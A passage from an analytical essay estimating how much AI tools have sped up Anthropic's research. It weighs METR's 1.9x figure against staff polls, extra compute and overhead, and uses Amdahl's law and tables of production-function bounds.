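In the second row, faster staff alone would make software research about 1.66 times as fast, and extra compute alone would make it 1.51 times as fast. Together they would make it 2.5 times as fast. Because the effects multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, 55 per cent to AI and 45 per cent to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, applies this split to METR's 80 per cent. AI then accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration, compute for 36 per cent and other causes for the remaining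 20 per cent.

AI's share of the speedup depends on how easily Anthropic could get more chips. If each extra chip costs more than the last, because it has to come from training or from paying customers, the company will add fewer and AI's share will be larger. According to the figures in Barlark's summary, that share reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of an extra chip rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. AI's share could also be larger if Anthropic was slow to move chips to research. For that delay to raise the share to 80 per cent, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

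Tadepalli infers the extra research compute mainly from Anthropic's incentives. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's total spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That total includes more than research, so it doesn't confirm the inference. Compute was also growing quickly before October 2025, so it can explain an acceleration only if research compute has since grown faster than its earlier trend.

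METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. Without AI, Anthropic's researchers would have had fewer experiments ready to run, and the company might never have bought the extra chips. In that sense AI also caused the speedup from those chips, and 80 per cent could be right. Tadepalli's lower share is the better guide to how much faster research would have gone with the same AI and no extra chips. Forecasters need that estimate if chips might become scarce, and so do governments deciding whether to limit research compute.

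One of METR's interviewees described their team as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". If that is typical, writing and debugging code are no longer the main limit. It also fits METR's finding that experiment compute wouldn't be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, provided Anthropic can keep adding chips.

### How the result compares with expectations

Most people who had published or reported an estimate expected less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected any substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt's range fits his view of staff productivity in the spring, because speeding up serial labour 1.55 times makes overall progress about 1.18 times as fast.

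Anthropic's estimates rose during the year. By late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5x or more. A system card for one of the company's Haiku models gave an estimate of about 1.7x. METR's figure reached 1.9x after more internal models became available.

In April, the company reasoned that overall progress would double only after a tenfold rise in uplift. Progress roughly doubled even though the speedup that staff reported rose only threefold, from about 4x in March to about 12x in October, so some part of that reasoning was badly wrong. Either staff speedups contributed more to progress than the company believed, or something else, such as extra chips or hiring, also contributed. The threefold rise is itself uncertain because the two polls asked different questions of different groups.

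METR's result didn't surprise Mowshowitz, who thought that anyone it did surprise had misjudged the earlier evidence. He considers progress several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland had earlier graded progress at about 75 per cent of the predicted pace, but they compared many of the scenario's predictions with events, not just the speed of research at one company.

### What the gap can reveal about overhead

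The 12-fold figure from October comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Even taken at face value, the polls may conflict less with METR's estimate than they seem to. With no extra compute, Greenblatt's formula converts a 12-fold staff speedup into software research about 3.9 times as fast and overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, which is close to the 3 that wouldn't have surprised METR.

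If the true figure is 1.9, a gap remains. Under the same formula, progress 1.9 times as fast requires staff to be only about 4.7 times as productive, even if AI caused all of the acceleration. The table shows what would have to be true for each explanation to account for the whole gap on its own.

| Explanation | What would close the gap |
|---|---|
| Staff overestimate their speed | They report about 2.5 times the true speedup |
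| AI doesn't help with some of the work | 14% of the original work goes no faster, and the rest goes 12 times as fast |
| Experiments need more chips than the formula assumes | Labour has an exponent of 0.34 instead of 0.55 |

All three explanations are believable. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and a quick emoji vote could easily be less accurate. Greenblatt considers a labour exponent as low as 0.3 somewhat plausible. Fourteen per cent of a 40-hour week is less than six hours, which checking results or repairing failed runs could easily fill. Smaller effects of all three kinds could together produce the same gap.

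Timing may explain part of the gap. The polls cover one month, but the benchmark trend covers about a year. If progress had sped up steadily over that year from its old pace to 2.8 times that pace, it would have averaged 1.9 times the old pace. Also, if staff became much faster in October, that would affect benchmark scores only after the company had trained a model with their improvements.

We therefore can't infer the amount of overhead from the gap. But the measured acceleration does put an upper limit on the share of work that AI hasn't sped up. If a fifth of the original work goes no faster, and researchers need the same mix of work as before, then by Amdahl's law the staff speedup must be less than fivefold. The next table applies this to METR's range, again using Greenblatt's formula and assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

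| Overall progress | Largest untouched share, no extra compute | Largest untouched share, compute grows with staff speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 51% | 69% |
| 1.9x | 21% | 43% |
| 3x | 8% | 25% |

In the invented week from the discussion of Amdahl's law, debugging, tending runs, and analysis and checking took 55 per cent of the time. If research is moving at 1.9 times the old pace, AI must already be speeding up some of that work, even if Tadepalli is right about the extra chips. If the figure is 1.3 times, with matching compute, AI might not be speeding up any of it.

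These limits are looser if researchers can shift towards the work AI does well, or if hiring or other causes contributed to the speed-up. They also depend on Greenblatt's exponents. With a labour exponent of 0.3 and no extra compute, staff would have to be about 17 times as productive for progress to be 1.9 times as fast, so at most 6 per cent of the work could remain at its original speed.

A company could tell these explanations apart with data it has or could collect. If staff overestimate their speed, timed tasks will show smaller gains than surveys do. If chips are the limit, teams that run small experiments should have sped up more than teams that need large ones. If overhead is the limit, finished experiments should spend a growing share of their time waiting for someone to find a fault, check a result or merge a change, even on teams with spare chips.
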